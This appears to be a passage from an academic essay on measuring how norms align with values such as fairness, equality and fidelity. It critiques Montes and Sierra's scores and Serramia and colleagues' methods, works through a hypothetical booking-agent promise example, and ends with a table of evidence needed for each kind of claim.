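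Montes and Sierra describe the equality norms as very neglectful of fairness because their fairness score is negative. Yet the same norms raise fairness by 0.31 compared with the baseline, from −0.59 to −0.28. A score of −0.28 means that about 36% of the evaders end up in the poorest fifth, against roughly 20% at the start. The formula ignores where the others go, so the score improves even though most evaders rise to the top. The absolute and relative scores lead to opposite conclusions about the norms, and neither describes the outcome well.

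The combined score also depends on where the zero is set, which is arbitrary. The fairness norms and the compromise tie at 0.56. If the zero for equality were a Gini index of 0.4 instead of 0.5, every equality score would fall by 0.2, and the combined scores would be about 0.37 for the fairness norms and 0.41 for the compromise. The compromise would then score higher, even though each agent's wealth was the same. Averaging the two values would avoid this problem but would still require an exchange rate between them.

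Montes and Sierra also divide the credit among the four norms using the Shapley value, which averages what each norm adds across every order in which the norms could be introduced. Tax collection accounts for 0.50 of the 0.61 gain in equality. For fairness, payouts, detection and fines contribute between 0.42 and 0.46 each, and tax collection contributes 0.19. These figures are differences, so they don't depend on where the scale's zero is set, but they still depend on the narrow definitions of both values.

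### Rules that matter for what they forbid

Another objection is that some norms serve a value regardless of their consequences. On this view, a rule against breaking promises serves fidelity because it forbids betrayal, and would do so even if it changed nobody's behaviour.

Serramia and colleagues' 2018 method fits this view better. A policy-maker directly assigns each norm a number from −1 to 1 for each value, before any simulation. In their example, a norm of wearing dark clothes at a funeral promotes respect. The program weights these numbers by the importance of the values, adds them up, and picks the best set of compatible norms.

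Some of the same researchers, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, later criticised this approach in *Value-aligned AI*, writing that the numbers are hard to choose and can bias the selection. Adding the numbers also lets many mediocre norms beat one important norm. If safety has a weight of 3 and convenience a weight of 1, four norms that promote only convenience outscore one that promotes safety. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020), the same three researchers therefore ask only for a ranking of the values and a list of which norms promote which values. Their method puts every set that contains the top-ranked norm above every set that doesn't. This avoids numerical weights, but it means that no number of lower-ranked norms can outweigh the top one.

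Defenders of the consequentialist measure can reply that acts are part of the world too. The state can include a list of broken promises, like the list of false claims suggested earlier for honesty.

Suppose the booking agent breaks 10 promises in every 100 conversations, but only 2 when it is given the rule "If you promise to hold a fare, hold it." Direct assignment might give the rule +1 for fidelity. If the state records only fares and payments, the rule might score 0, provided the agent always finds the customer another seat at the same price. If the state lists broken promises, the rule's score includes the eight it prevented per 100 conversations.

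If the agent ignores the rule and still breaks 10 promises, the list of broken promises gives a relative alignment of 0, while direct assignment still gives +1. If the agent complies by never promising anything, the list contains no broken promises, although customers have lost a useful service. Whether that counts as fidelity depends on how fidelity is defined, a question that doesn't arise with direct assignment.

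The reply works less well when promises conflict. Suppose keeping one promise would force five other agents to break theirs. A rule that tells the agent to break its promise leads to one broken promise instead of five, so it gets the higher score. Many people think fidelity requires the agent to keep its own word, not to minimise broken promises overall. Sierra and colleagues' step score belongs to a particular agent, so a designer could count only that agent's promises. But if breaking one promise today would save the same agent from breaking two tomorrow, breaking it still gives the higher total. An average of bounded scores always permits such trades, which an absolute prohibition would rule out.

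Listing acts in the state therefore answers the objection for ordinary cases, where the question is whether a rule leads people to keep more promises. Direct assignment better records that a community regards a rule as binding in itself, but no observation could show that the assigned number is wrong. A company that cares about both a rule's effect on behavior and whether the community regards it as binding should report the two numbers side by side, because averaging them would combine a prediction with a commitment.

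### What each claim needs

The table lists the main claims someone might make from an estimate. All of them also require a score that tracks the value and an effect too large for sampling or simulator error to explain.

| Claim | Example | What the numbers must mean | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | "The rule raises honesty." | Order is enough if the rule does at least as well at every cut-off; otherwise, equal intervals | The share of paths at each level, with and without the rule, and human agreement on the order of the levels |
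| Ranking | "Rule A serves honesty better than rule B." | The same as for sign | The same comparison between A and B, and, if neither is ahead at every cut-off, human judgements of which improvements are larger |
| Size | "A raises honesty twice as much as B." | Equal intervals | Consistent comparisons of improvements, example texts for several points on the scale, and a check of the simulated effect against a real one |
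| Comparison across values | "The rule gains more in honesty than it loses in equality." | A common unit for both values | An exchange rate that the people affected accept, or the range of rates for which the claim holds |
| Absolute score | "With a score of 0.65, the forum is honest." | Equal intervals and a zero or threshold with a stated meaning | Human-scored reference texts, including examples just above and just below the threshold |
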